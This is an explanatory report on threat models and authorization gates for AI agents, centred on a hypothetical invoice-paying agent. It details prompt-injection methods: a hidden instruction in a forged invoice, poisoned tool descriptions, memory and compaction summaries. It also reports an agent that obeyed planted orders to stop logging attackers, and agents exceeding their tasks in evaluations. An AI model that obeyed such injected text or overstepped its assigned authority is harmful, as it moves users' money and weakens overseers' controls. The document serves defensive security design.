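# Threat models for AI agents that act with a user's authority

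## What a threat model for an acting agent must state

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act for a user. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) notes that such agents read e-mail, documents and web pages, and also send messages, edit files and move money. Their power to do this comes from user authority rather than from the model. User authority means the permissions and credentials of the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. When an agent pays the wrong account, the bank therefore receives a valid instruction from its customer.

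A threat model is a statement of what an attacker may do to a system and what the system still guarantees when the attacker does it. Threat modeling is about half a century older than AI agents, and most of its vocabulary applies to them. The new difficulty is that the component that selects an agent's next action also processes whatever strangers send it.

### From a request to an effect

A hypothetical company has an agent that reads emailed invoices and can pay them from the company's bank account. Policy allows payments of up to $5,000 without human approval, as long as they total no more than $10,000 a day. Any other payment needs approval from two of three named finance staff. An attacker emails the agent a forged invoice for $12,000.

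The first example is an honest invoice. The user, here the company, asks the agent to pay whatever is due. An orchestrator passes that task and the invoice to the model. The orchestrator is the component, model or code, that assigns work to agents and carries messages, tool calls and approvals between them. The model returns text, part of which is formatted as a tool call with the supplier, amount and account for the payment. This call is still a proposal, meaning an action the agent has requested but that has not yet run.

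The proposal goes to the policy gate, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows each proposal, refuses it or sends it for approval. A $3,000 payment passes if it keeps the day's total within the limit. A $12,000 payment goes to the approvers, the people or models whose consent the gate requires before certain actions run. The company uses a k-of-n rule, which means the action runs only if at least k of n named approvers consent, in this case two of three. Once the gate has allowed the payment, the executor, the component that holds the bank credentials, calls the bank's payment service, which moves the money. This transfer is the first effect, meaning a change in the world that a tool has carried out.

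Real systems divide this chain in different places. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) uses a planner, a gate with three verdicts, an executor and an auditor. The executor re-checks the credential behind each action before running it, and the auditor reviews the ledger and reports unresolved items. According to *AuthorityLens* (2026), current agent products combine permission modes, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can access) and review by people or models. *AGATE* (2026) has three layers, which are the model's context, the middleware that dispatches tool calls, and the host's assets, such as files and credentials. It judges security by changes to the host's assets.

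That last choice seems right. A model that proposes a fraudulent payment has not yet caused any loss, and if the gate blocks the payment, the system has worked. It also follows that the gate must ignore the model's claims about whether an action is authorized. If the model writes that finance has already approved the payment, that is just more model output, and *AGATE* rules it out as a reason to let any action run.

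### The five parts

A threat model for an agent has to state:

1. what the system protects, and the property it claims;
2. who the parties are;
3. which parts must work for the claim to hold;
4. what the attacker can do;
5. which cases the claim leaves out.

The property should be one whose failure an observer could detect. *AgentCap* (2026), a design that gives agents narrow signed permissions, claims that a compromised agent can exercise only the authority written into a valid permission, and that one agent can pass authority to another only where policy allows it and only in reduced form. A single action outside the permission would disprove this. For the invoice company, the natural property is that no payment leaves the account unless it falls within the limits or two of the three staff have consented to it. This is much weaker than "no fraudulent payment leaves the account", because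 paying a forged invoice for $4,000 can satisfy it.

Money is also only one of the assets to protect. *Agent libOS* (2026) lists files, running processes, provider credentials, finite resource budgets, and the records people need to explain or recover an operation. A company that protects its bank balance but not its payment log may be unable to tell which payments to dispute.

A threat model must state its assumptions about each party, because published work disagrees about the most important one, the agent. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) trusts the user, distrusts every outside source of content, and treats the agent as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not set out to violate the user's goals but may mistake malicious content for an instruction. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* assumes that the adversary is the agent itself, or an attacker who has subverted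 it. Both assumptions can lead an engineer to build the same gate, but they have different implications for softer defences. For example, asking the model to flag a suspicious invoice is useful if the model is honest but gullible, and useless if it is the adversary.

The trusted parts, known in security as the trusted computing base, are the components whose failure alone can break the guarantee. *AgentCap* lists its policy engine, the wrapper around its tools, its authorisation gateway, its cryptographic keys and the underlying transport. *Agent libOS* includes components as low-level as the Python interpreter and the host operating system, as well as the human operator at the moment when the system accepts an approval. The invoice company requires two consents so that no single member of the finance staff has to be on the list. This works as long as the gate counts consents correctly.

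A threat model that lists trusted components should state in what sense it trusts the model itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the core model weights and the system prompt as trusted, but it also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking before it runs. These statements are compatible if the first is about attackers who replace the weights and the second is about attackers who only give the model text. A reader who sees only the first could easily conclude that the design relies on the model behaving well.

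*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) defines the attacker's powers concisely: the attacker controls content but not code. Content includes web pages, e-mail bodies, support tickets, the output of earlier tool calls and messages from other agents. The attacker cannot change the framework, the tools or the policy. *Agent libOS* assumes the attacker controls more, including the model's output and the free-text answers that people type in. It also considers an attacker who gets the model to combine actions that are each plausible alone but dangerous together.

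Finally, a threat model must state which cases are out of scope, meaning that it gives no guarantee for them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* excludes collusion between agents, leaks through side channels and tampering with the software supply chain. Collusion means that two or more parties whom the design treats as independent act together against it. Designers often also exclude coercion, in which an approver knowingly gives a genuine approval under threat or pressure.

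A less obvious exclusion is harm caused by a flawed policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes that the policy matches the user's intent, and gives no guarantee about unsafe actions that the policy permits. *AgentCap* likewise gives no guarantee if the policy is too permissive or its author wrongly trusted a source. At the invoice company, an attacker who knows the limits can send two forged $5,000 invoices a day. If the model proposes both payments, the gate allows them without notifying an approver, and the company loses $50,000 in a five-day week even though every component works as designed.

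### What "secure against prompt injection" leaves open

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. Suppose a vendor offers the invoice company an agent that it describes only as "secure against prompt injection".

The company cannot tell which property it is buying. The vendor may mean that the model seldom follows planted instructions, or that the gate stops unauthorised payments even when the model follows them. The first claim could be true of a product that has no gate. The phrase also leaves unclear who counts as an outsider. A long-standing supplier whose mailbox an attacker has taken over could be read as either an outsider or a business partner.

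The threat model must also state what the claim depends on. Suppose the orchestrator is a model that reads the invoices, and the gate relies on the orchestrator to report whether finance has consented. The attacker's text then reaches the component that reports approvals. The vendor's tests might miss this if they planted instructions only in e-mail bodies, not in attachments or tool outputs. Without a list of the attacker's powers, the buyer has no reason to ask about the gap.

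A forged invoice may contain no instructions to the agent, only a convincing bill with the attacker's account number on it. If the agent pays it, the vendor can truthfully say that no prompt injection took place. Unless the threat model lists the attacks it excludes, the user may not know beforehand that this one wasn't covered.

The company could hold someone to a more detailed claim, which would state that an attacker who controls any text the agent reads, but not the gate, the executor or the bank connection, cannot cause a payment outside the limits unless two of the three staff consent. It would also state that false invoices within the limits are out of scope.

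### The reference monitor and the second key

The policy gate descends directly from work in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Earlier defences had tried to keep intruders out, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who has legitimate access and writes a program to seize control from within. An agent's model is in much the same position, since nobody can defend the system by locking the model out.

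The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to any program, data or device against a list of authorised kinds of access. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not count as the mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse and test completely.

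The same questions reveal weaknesses in many agent designs. If the invoice agent can also run shell commands on the machine that stores the bank credentials, it can reach the bank without going through the gate. If the gate uses a second language model to judge whether an invoice looks genuine, nobody can completely analyse that part of the gate.

Anderson also called for defining the threats before designing against them. The study lists what the reference monitor does not cover, including user authentication, physical security and the protection of communications. It does not accept attack testing as a substitute for this work, concluding that when a team of hired attackers fails to break in, the system's security remains unknown.

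Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object for authority. They concluded that designers should be suspicious of schemes that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Approvals raise a similar worry, and the usual response is approval binding, which ties an approval to one exact action so that nobody can use it for another. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares several versions. Saltzer and Schroeder also concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is hard to provide for an agent that has just read forty e-mails.

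Saltzer and Schroeder also described separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The two-of-three rule applies the same principle. Its strength depends on how separate the keys are. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) measures this with the authority cut, which is the smallest number of independent approvers whose compromise yields a valid approval of a false claim.

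Separation of duty is a related principle from accounting. David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that computer security had concentrated on military secrecy and neglected businesses' need to keep their records correct. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints their paper with a summary by Donn Parker and Peter Neumann. The summary gives the example of purchasing, in which one person submits the requisition, another cuts the purchase order, a third receives the goods and a fourth authorises payment. Unlike separation of privilege, which requires two keys for one act, separation of duty divides the steps of a transaction among several people, so that each step can expose a lie in another. A forged invoice, for example, has no matching purchase order or delivery. Two signatures would do little to protect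 the invoice company if both signers looked only at the invoice.

### The agent as a confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file to receive the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost the billing information.

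The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence. The compiler then ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and in Hardy's words it had "no way to keep them apart".

The forged invoice plays the same role as the file name. The agent holds the company's authority over the bank account, but it takes the payee and the amount from a document that a stranger wrote. If the model proposes paying $12,000 to the attacker's account, the tool call looks exactly like one the company wanted, because it doesn't record who wanted the payment. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* studies this failure in agent frameworks where the application holds a payment key or a mailbox, and it treats the model as an untrusted parser of text.

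The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in two ways. Hardy's user was at least allowed to run the compiler, whereas the sender of an e-mail has no authority in the company at all. The compiler also treated the file name only as a file name. A model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so an invoice can supply the entire action as well as a value used in that action.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, the user would supply another for the debugging output, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no token to hand over. The invoice company could likewise give its agent one token for each supplier account that finance has already checked. An e-mail could still influence which supplier the agent pays, but it could not introduce a new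 account, so the forged invoice would fail before it reached an approver.

This works less well for a supplier the company has never paid before, because the account details often come from the invoice itself. *AgentCap* leaves the policy writer to decide which sources may justify a protected value such as an account number. The company has made no such rule. Its gate compares $12,000 with the limit and sends the request to finance, where two people who have never heard of the supplier can release the money.

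## Prompt injection and the assumption that the agent may propose anything

The request for $12,000 that reaches finance starts as an ordinary e-mail. Suppose the attacker has added a line to the forged invoice, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to pay today and to treat the new bank details as confirmed. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The e-mail arrives at the address the company gives to all its suppliers.
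2. The agent's software starts a session. It gives the model the company's standing instructions and then the task, which is to pay whatever is due.
3. The model returns a call to the mail tool. The tool fetches the invoice, and the software adds its text, including the white line, to what the model has already read.
4. The model continues the text, and the continuation is a call to the payment tool with the attacker's account number and $12,000.
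5. The software passes that call to the policy gate as a proposal.

An honest invoice goes through the same steps, and only the values in the call differ. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a similar case, in which an agent reads a vendor's document containing a planted instruction, reads a sensitive internal file, and then tries to e-mail someone outside the company. The same call to the e-mail tool would be harmless if the message drew only on public documents, so the name of the tool doesn't show whether a proposal is an attack.

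### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

A model reads a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software labels which parts come from the company, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give tool output less authority. But the labels are part of the same stream, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned and can fail on unfamiliar wording. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites work by Zverev and colleagues, who devised a formal measure of how well models separate instructions from data and found that the models they evaluated did it poorly.

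Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into a web form and the database would run them. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the form's contents separately. That fix doesn't carry over well to an agent that pays invoices, because the agent can't make a payment without interpreting the invoice and acting on its contents.

One alternative is to look inside the model for the text that caused a tool call. AttnLocate, from *What Guides the Agent?*, does this with attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Across ten agent configurations, it caught an average of 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged an average of 6.7% of legitimate ones. Those are good rates for a detector, but if its misses were independent, an attacker who sent twenty malicious invoices would have about a 75% chance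 of getting at least one past it.

For forged data, as opposed to planted instructions, there is also a mathematical limit. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* proves it for any check that sees only text, with nothing else to show who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that the check admits the account number in a record when a legitimate source wrote the record, and let p_A be the same probability when the attacker wrote it. Then

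p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

Here P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the check reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The result follows because the check's chance of admitting the number is a function of the text alone, with values between 0 and 1. The average of such a function cannot differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance.

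If a check admits 95% of genuine account numbers and the distance between genuine and forged invoices is 0.1, it must also admit at least 85% of forged numbers. If the attacker copies genuine invoices perfectly, the distance is zero and the check admits forged numbers as often as genuine ones. Labeling text as "user" or "tool" doesn't help, because genuine and forged invoices arrive through the same mail tool. The company needs a source the attacker cannot write to, such as the finance department's own record of checked accounts.

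Planted instructions are easier to catch, since genuine invoices seldom contain instructions for the software that reads them. The white line may therefore help defenders detect the attack, and an attacker might do better to leave it out.

### Where an attacker can put text

The mailbox is only one way in. A threat model should list every route by which text reaches the model:

- **User text.** Employees paste things. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* counts pasted text as the user's own, so a supplier's e-mail that someone copies into the chat arrives with the user's standing.
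- **Documents and messages.** These include attachments, web pages and text too pale for a person to see.
- **Tool results.** Any database record or log entry can carry an outsider's words, if an outsider could write to that field.
- **Tool descriptions.** The model reads a description of each tool before using it, and whoever publishes the tool writes the description.
- **Memory.** Some agents keep notes between sessions. If an agent can edit a project instruction file that its software later loads as a user message, one successful injection can carry over into the next session.
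- **Summaries of long conversations.** A model writes these, and they can repeat an attacker's text without saying where it came from.

Messages from other agents belong on the list too, since an agent that has read the forged invoice can pass its contents on.

Deployed products have had failures of this kind. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, François Deruty of the security firm Sekoia cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that became public in 2025, as proof that instructions hidden in an e-mail can work. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, adds that EchoLeak could extract data without the user doing anything. Deruty thinks defences have since adapted but the principle still holds.

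Adrien Merveille of Check Point, another security firm, told Clubic about an unnamed company whose agents reviewed its security logs. Attackers used a free-text field in their web requests to tell the agent to stop logging their address for ten minutes. The agent complied, and the attackers later told it to resume in another hidden message. This is a vendor's anecdote, but it shows how obscure an entry point can be.

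Ox Security, a vendor, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents through a shared protocol) and agent skills (packaged instructions for a task). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, among those it flagged as suspicious, Ox found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the servers and 26% of the skills. The shares among all servers and skills would be lower.

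Summaries can undo a defence that worked. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can take in, the software has a model summarise the earlier turns, which is called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In all of them, the summary appeared where a permission checker would look for the user's latest request.

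In one banking example, a user asks about spending in March, and the agent reads a transaction record that contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent, a system that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request, blocks the transfer. Compaction then produces a summary that lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent derives a new list from the summary, and this one permits a transfer to the attacker.

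Better summarising models fix only part of this. They usually marked planted instructions as suspicious but rarely marked planted data. In one test, the user had already said which account to pay the rent into, and the attacker's notice gave a different one as plain information. The permissions that Progent derived from a summary allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it. The remedy is to authenticate each user message on arrival and show the permission checker only those messages, while the agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked test episodes with this change, no attacker action went through.

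### How often injection works now

Aljumaily and colleagues recount that in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The reported attack success rate for most of those defences had been near zero. The rates rose because Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies a defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Defences still need to be tested against adaptive attacks, but these percentages don't describe current models.

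*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives a better baseline, from a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several model families, so not all of the weaknesses were specific to individual products.

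These rates are per attempt, and an attacker can easily send many e-mails. If attempts were independent, eight e-mails would give an attacker about even odds of succeeding at least once against a model with an 8.5% rate, and 200 would give a 63% chance against one with a 0.5% rate. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker may learn from failures or keep repeating an idea that will never work. But a company that receives thousands of invoices a year still shouldn't treat a 0.5% rate as negligible.

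Newer models seem to be at least as resistant, though the evidence comes largely from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. In the same round of testing, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, so resistance to outsiders is a poor guide to how a model treats a dishonest user. Cross attributes to OpenAI a score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol's robustness to injection through outside content. That figure is second-hand and comes without test details, so it can't be compared with the competition's rates.

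Independent testing of newer models continues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring public competition that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute and major developers. The competition held rounds up to August 2026, and its scenarios include unintended financial transactions.

Automated attacks on leading models have had mixed results. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports on two systems, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that train a model to write injections by rewarding it for each success. Neither found a successful attack against leading models, so neither had any reward to learn from. These failures may reflect the attackers' limits more than the models' robustness, since the paper also notes that OpenAI reported success with GPT-Red, an internal attack model it trained by self-play. The security vendor PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach*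 to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider, though it has an obvious interest in that result.

Work on small models shows why the type of attacker matters. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH trained agents to check before each action whether it served the user's request. Off-the-shelf injections then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had picked as known weak spots. The second sample is small, and the two figures come from different sets of tasks, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would underestimate the risk.

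The same study found that training a model on a larger set of successful attacks can protect it less well against new ones. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. Yet new attacks hijacked the model trained on PISmith's attacks in up to 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. A vendor's claim to have tested against thousands of injections therefore means little unless the vendor also says how many different kinds there were.

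All of these figures measure what happens when someone attempts an injection. In April 2026 Google published a study of how often people attempt it on the public web. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for typical injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to classify the matches and people to review the results. Many injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI systems off a site. The malicious ones tried to steal data or delete files, and most were unsophisticated. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

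Google gave no absolute counts, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media and would never include an attack on a company's invoice mailbox. The study is decent evidence that web attackers were still experimenting in early 2026, but it provides almost no evidence about targeted payment fraud.

### Three assumptions about the agent

Some published work assumes the agent is honest but vulnerable, some assumes it is fully adversarial, and some assumes the model obeys the attacker every time.

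The honest-but-vulnerable assumption allows the most flexible defences. Under it, training, warnings and detectors are all worth having, and they can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. But these defences cover only the kind of failure assumed. AttnLocate, for instance, classifies an action as malicious only if it finds an outside passage that guided the action without the authority to do so. If the model misreads $1,200 as $12,000, there may be no such passage. The tool also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model often don't have.

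*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* treats the agent as fully adversarial, meaning that it may attempt any action for any reason. The monitor that checks the agent's proposals makes no assumptions about how the model reasons, so the guarantee still holds if the model changes or a new injection technique appears. However, the designer cannot rely on the model's good judgement and has to write every important distinction into the policy.

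The paper's main example is a rule that blocks an external message if it depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. A naive version for payments would block any payment that depends on untrusted text, which would prevent the agent from paying any invoice the company receives.

The always-obedient model is closer to a testing method. Aljumaily and colleagues simulate a compromised model that always follows the attacker and tries every variation of every attack in a library. The table gives the share of simulated attacks that produced at least one unauthorised effect, next to results for weaker attackers.

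| Defence | One disguised attempt | Up to 25 adaptive attempts | Model that always obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Marking outside text, plus a model as detector | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 53% | 85% | 92% |
| Hardened checks on the details of each call | 15% | 31% | 62% |
| Permissions tied to the user's task, plus a rule on confidential data | 4% | 8% | 23% |

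The benefit is a worst-case number that doesn't depend on how susceptible the current model is to prompt injection. The 23% in the bottom row involved no severe actions, only harm done through actions the policy allowed, such as a permitted report with false contents. However, the number covers only the attacks in the library, whereas a proof under the fully adversarial assumption covers every proposal the monitor can receive.

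The detector's 100% in the middle column is also suspect, because the researchers assumed in the simulation that such defences weaken with repeated attempts. When they ran two small real models, marking and detection cut obedience to 12% in one and 0% in the other. They acknowledge that the second result contradicts their assumption. But those runs used only fixed attacks, so they don't show what a persistent attacker would achieve. In the runs with task-bound permissions, the two models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%.

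For a guarantee about payments, the fully adversarial assumption is the best of the three. It covers injection, ordinary model error and unprompted misbehaviour, because a gate that stops an unauthorised $12,000 payment stops it whether the model was tricked, misread a decimal point, paid the same bill twice or misbehaved unprompted. Such misbehaviour is no longer hypothetical. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that in 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, documented agents going beyond their assigned tasks in an OpenAI evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites recent incident disclosures as a reason for raising its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low.

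The assumption that the agent may propose anything may be too pessimistic about models that resist more than 99% of attacks, and it may lead to some of the company's work being blocked. But it only limits what the guarantee may rely on, so the company can still add a detector. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding one to the task-bound permissions cut the success rate of a single disguised attempt from about 4% to 0.3%. The rate stayed at 23% when the model always obeyed the attacker, and the detector blocked 4.5% of legitimate tasks. Whether a detector is worthwhile depends on how many attacks the company expects, and the guarantee holds with or without one.

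### Why the guarantee has to be about effects

Nobody knows how to guarantee what a model will propose, given how models process text, but a guarantee about which payments happen can hold even when the model fails completely.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* measures the gap between what a model proposes and what takes effect. In one experiment with 48 synthetic tasks, a model could request a protected action, such as a reimbursement, using an invalid approval proof. It could also take a safer step, such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. If it requested the action, ordinary code in the tool checked the proof before the action ran.

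| Model | Requested the action | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the right-hand column follow from the design, since the code rejects every invalid proof. Any other result would have meant a bug or a way around the check. The zeros don't show that such checks work in deployed systems, where someone may have left a second route to the payment tool. The experiment does show that the same trials can support different conclusions, depending on what is measured. A test that counted requests would rank Llama as far more dangerous than Claude, but the outcomes for the account holder were identical.

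It is also unfair to blame the models for every bad request. A model can notice an old date or the wrong signer's name, but it can't verify a cryptographic signature by reading it, so the tool has to do that. A refusal also didn't have to end the task. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model the true state of the records, and it chose a safe next step every time. A real agent may not get such accurate information.

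Measuring effects also reveals weak gates. Aljumaily and colleagues judged every defence by the calls that actually ran. A program independent of the defence put the details of each call into a standard form. When attackers made a single disguised attempt, 15% of attacks succeeded against both a naive check on those details and a hardened one. When attackers varied the details, for example by hiding an extra recipient in a list, the naive check failed in 85% of campaigns and the hardened one in 31%.

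The agent's proposals still matter to the invoice company. Finance staff have to spend time reviewing each bad proposal above the payment limits, and they may eventually approve one by mistake. Payments within the limits need no human approval, so whether a forged invoice gets paid depends only on the model's judgement.

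## Deciding which parts of the pipeline must be trusted

A gate can stop an unauthorised $12,000 payment even when the model fails completely, but only if every payment reaches the gate, the limits are the ones the company intended, and nobody has another route to the bank. The company must check and protect every component these conditions depend on, so its list of trusted components should be as short as possible without leaving any out.

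### Three questions for each component

A workable procedure asks the same questions about every component:

1. If an attacker controlled this component and no other trusted part, could an unauthorised effect follow?
2. Could a check elsewhere prevent that effect, so that the design no longer has to trust the component?
3. Who can verify that the component works?

The first question assumes a hostile agent, because the threat model already allows the agent to propose anything. This assumption changes some answers. For example, a false entry in a list of supplier accounts may be all the attacker needs if the agent will propose a payment to that account. The list would look harmless if the agent behaved well, because a false entry moves no money by itself.

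For the second question, a check counts only if it acts before the effect. A company that compares its payments with its purchase orders each month may catch a fraud and recover some of the money, but only after it has paid. The check also replaces the component on the list of trusted parts, so the swap is worthwhile only if the check is easier to verify than the component.

A component is usually easier to verify when ordinary code replaces a model. The whole system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* is 1,635 lines of Python and a file of 17 rules, which an engineer can read from start to finish, as nobody can with a language model. The company needs a different design if a component that nobody can verify can cause an unauthorised effect that no check can stop.

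### The invoice company's components

For the invoice company, an unauthorised effect is a payment outside the limits without the consent of two of the three finance staff.

| Component | Could it cause an unauthorised payment? | What could take it off the list | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request and device | No, because the limits apply whoever asks | The gate's fixed limits | IT staff |
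| Model | No, if every payment passes the gate | The gate | Nobody, completely |
| Prompt | No, for the same reason | The gate | Anyone can read it, but nobody can be sure of its effect |
| Memory | Only if the gate reads it | Keeping it away from the gate | Whoever can inspect the notes |
| Tool servers | Yes, if the payment tool changes the amount after the gate's check | A limit at the bank, in part | The tool's developer or an outside reviewer |
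| Policy gate | Yes | A limit at the bank, in part | Engineers who read it and attack it |
| Policy text | Yes | Nothing | Its owner |
| Executor's credentials | Yes, if an attacker can use them elsewhere | A bank that accepts payments only from the executor, in part | Security staff and the bank |
| Approval display | Yes, if it deceives two approvers | Independent displays | The approvers, against another source |
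| Key store | Yes, if it holds the keys that sign approvals | Approvers who hold their own keys | Security staff |
| Log | Only if the gate relies on it | A separate payment counter | An auditor |
| Records the gate consults | Yes | A second, independent source | The owner of each record |

The model and the prompt don't need to be trusted because the gate checks the actions they lead to. Relying on the prompt alone works badly. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* gave three models a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Of 59 attempts to get around the rules, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. These figures count a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone could approve its own request, so a deployment with an attentive person would have done better. The models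 were also inconsistent: five runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, even with output randomness at its lowest setting.

Security specialists from AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute (a training organisation) reach the same view in guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They write that "the model is never the control" and recommend a gate that refuses every tool call unless a rule allows it.

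This company can leave the user's device off its list of trusted parts only because the limits are the same for everyone. In other designs, the user's request decides what the agent may do. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a member of staff signs a sequence of instructions in advance. Ordinary code then releases one instruction at a time and rejects any tool call that doesn't fit it. The planning model no longer has to be trusted, since it can reach the keys and tools only through that code. But the signing key and the device that holds it must now be trusted. The scheme suits only work that someone can specify beforehand, and the paper excludes agents that choose their tools and arguments freely as they go.

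Tool servers should be assessed separately. A mail tool that returns false content to the agent gives the attacker no new power, because the threat model already assumes the attacker can write what the agent reads. The payment tool acts after the gate has finished, so no later check inside the company can correct what it does. A payment limit at the bank would cap the losses from a bad payment tool and also catch some of the gate's errors.

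The log must be trusted if the gate uses it to add up the day's payments, even though a false record of a payment doesn't itself move money. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the log silently lost 31% of its records when eight processes wrote to it at once. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. If the company's log lost payments at that rate, a gate with a $10,000 daily limit would let through about $14,560.

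### What five designs ask their users to trust

Two of the five designs are new here. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. The gateway verifies the cryptographic signature on each user message, then applies that user's permissions to the tool calls that follow. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents CommitGate, which helps a service check that an approval is still valid when a change becomes permanent.

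| Design | Declared trusted parts | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | The code that intercepts actions, the tracker of what influenced each action, and the monitor that applies the policy | The policy matches the user's intent and doesn't let the agent alter the policy or the running processes |
| *AgentCap* | Policy engine, tool wrapper, gateway, cryptographic keys and transport | The policy is right, and so are the labels that say which sources to trust and which outcomes are suspicious |
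| Kodathala (aiAuthZ) | The gateway's machine and master key, each user's secret key, transport, and a shared store of used message codes and call counts | The agent has no other tools that do the same things |
| Santos-Grueiro (CommitGate) | CommitGate, its policy, the component that makes the change, and the issuers of the records it consults | The issuers are honest and the policy names every relevant fact |
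| Aljumaily and colleagues | Monitor, policy, tool implementations, tracker of untrusted data, and approval channel | The user's request states what the user wants |

The lists differ mainly because the systems make different claims. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* has rules about what influenced an action, so a gap in tracking those influences could hide a fact that a rule needs. *AgentCap* issues signed permissions, which are worthless if an attacker has the signing key. aiAuthZ claims to identify which person sent a message, so it depends on that person's secret key staying secret. CommitGate claims that an approval still holds when the change happens, so it depends on every service that can report whether the approval is still valid.

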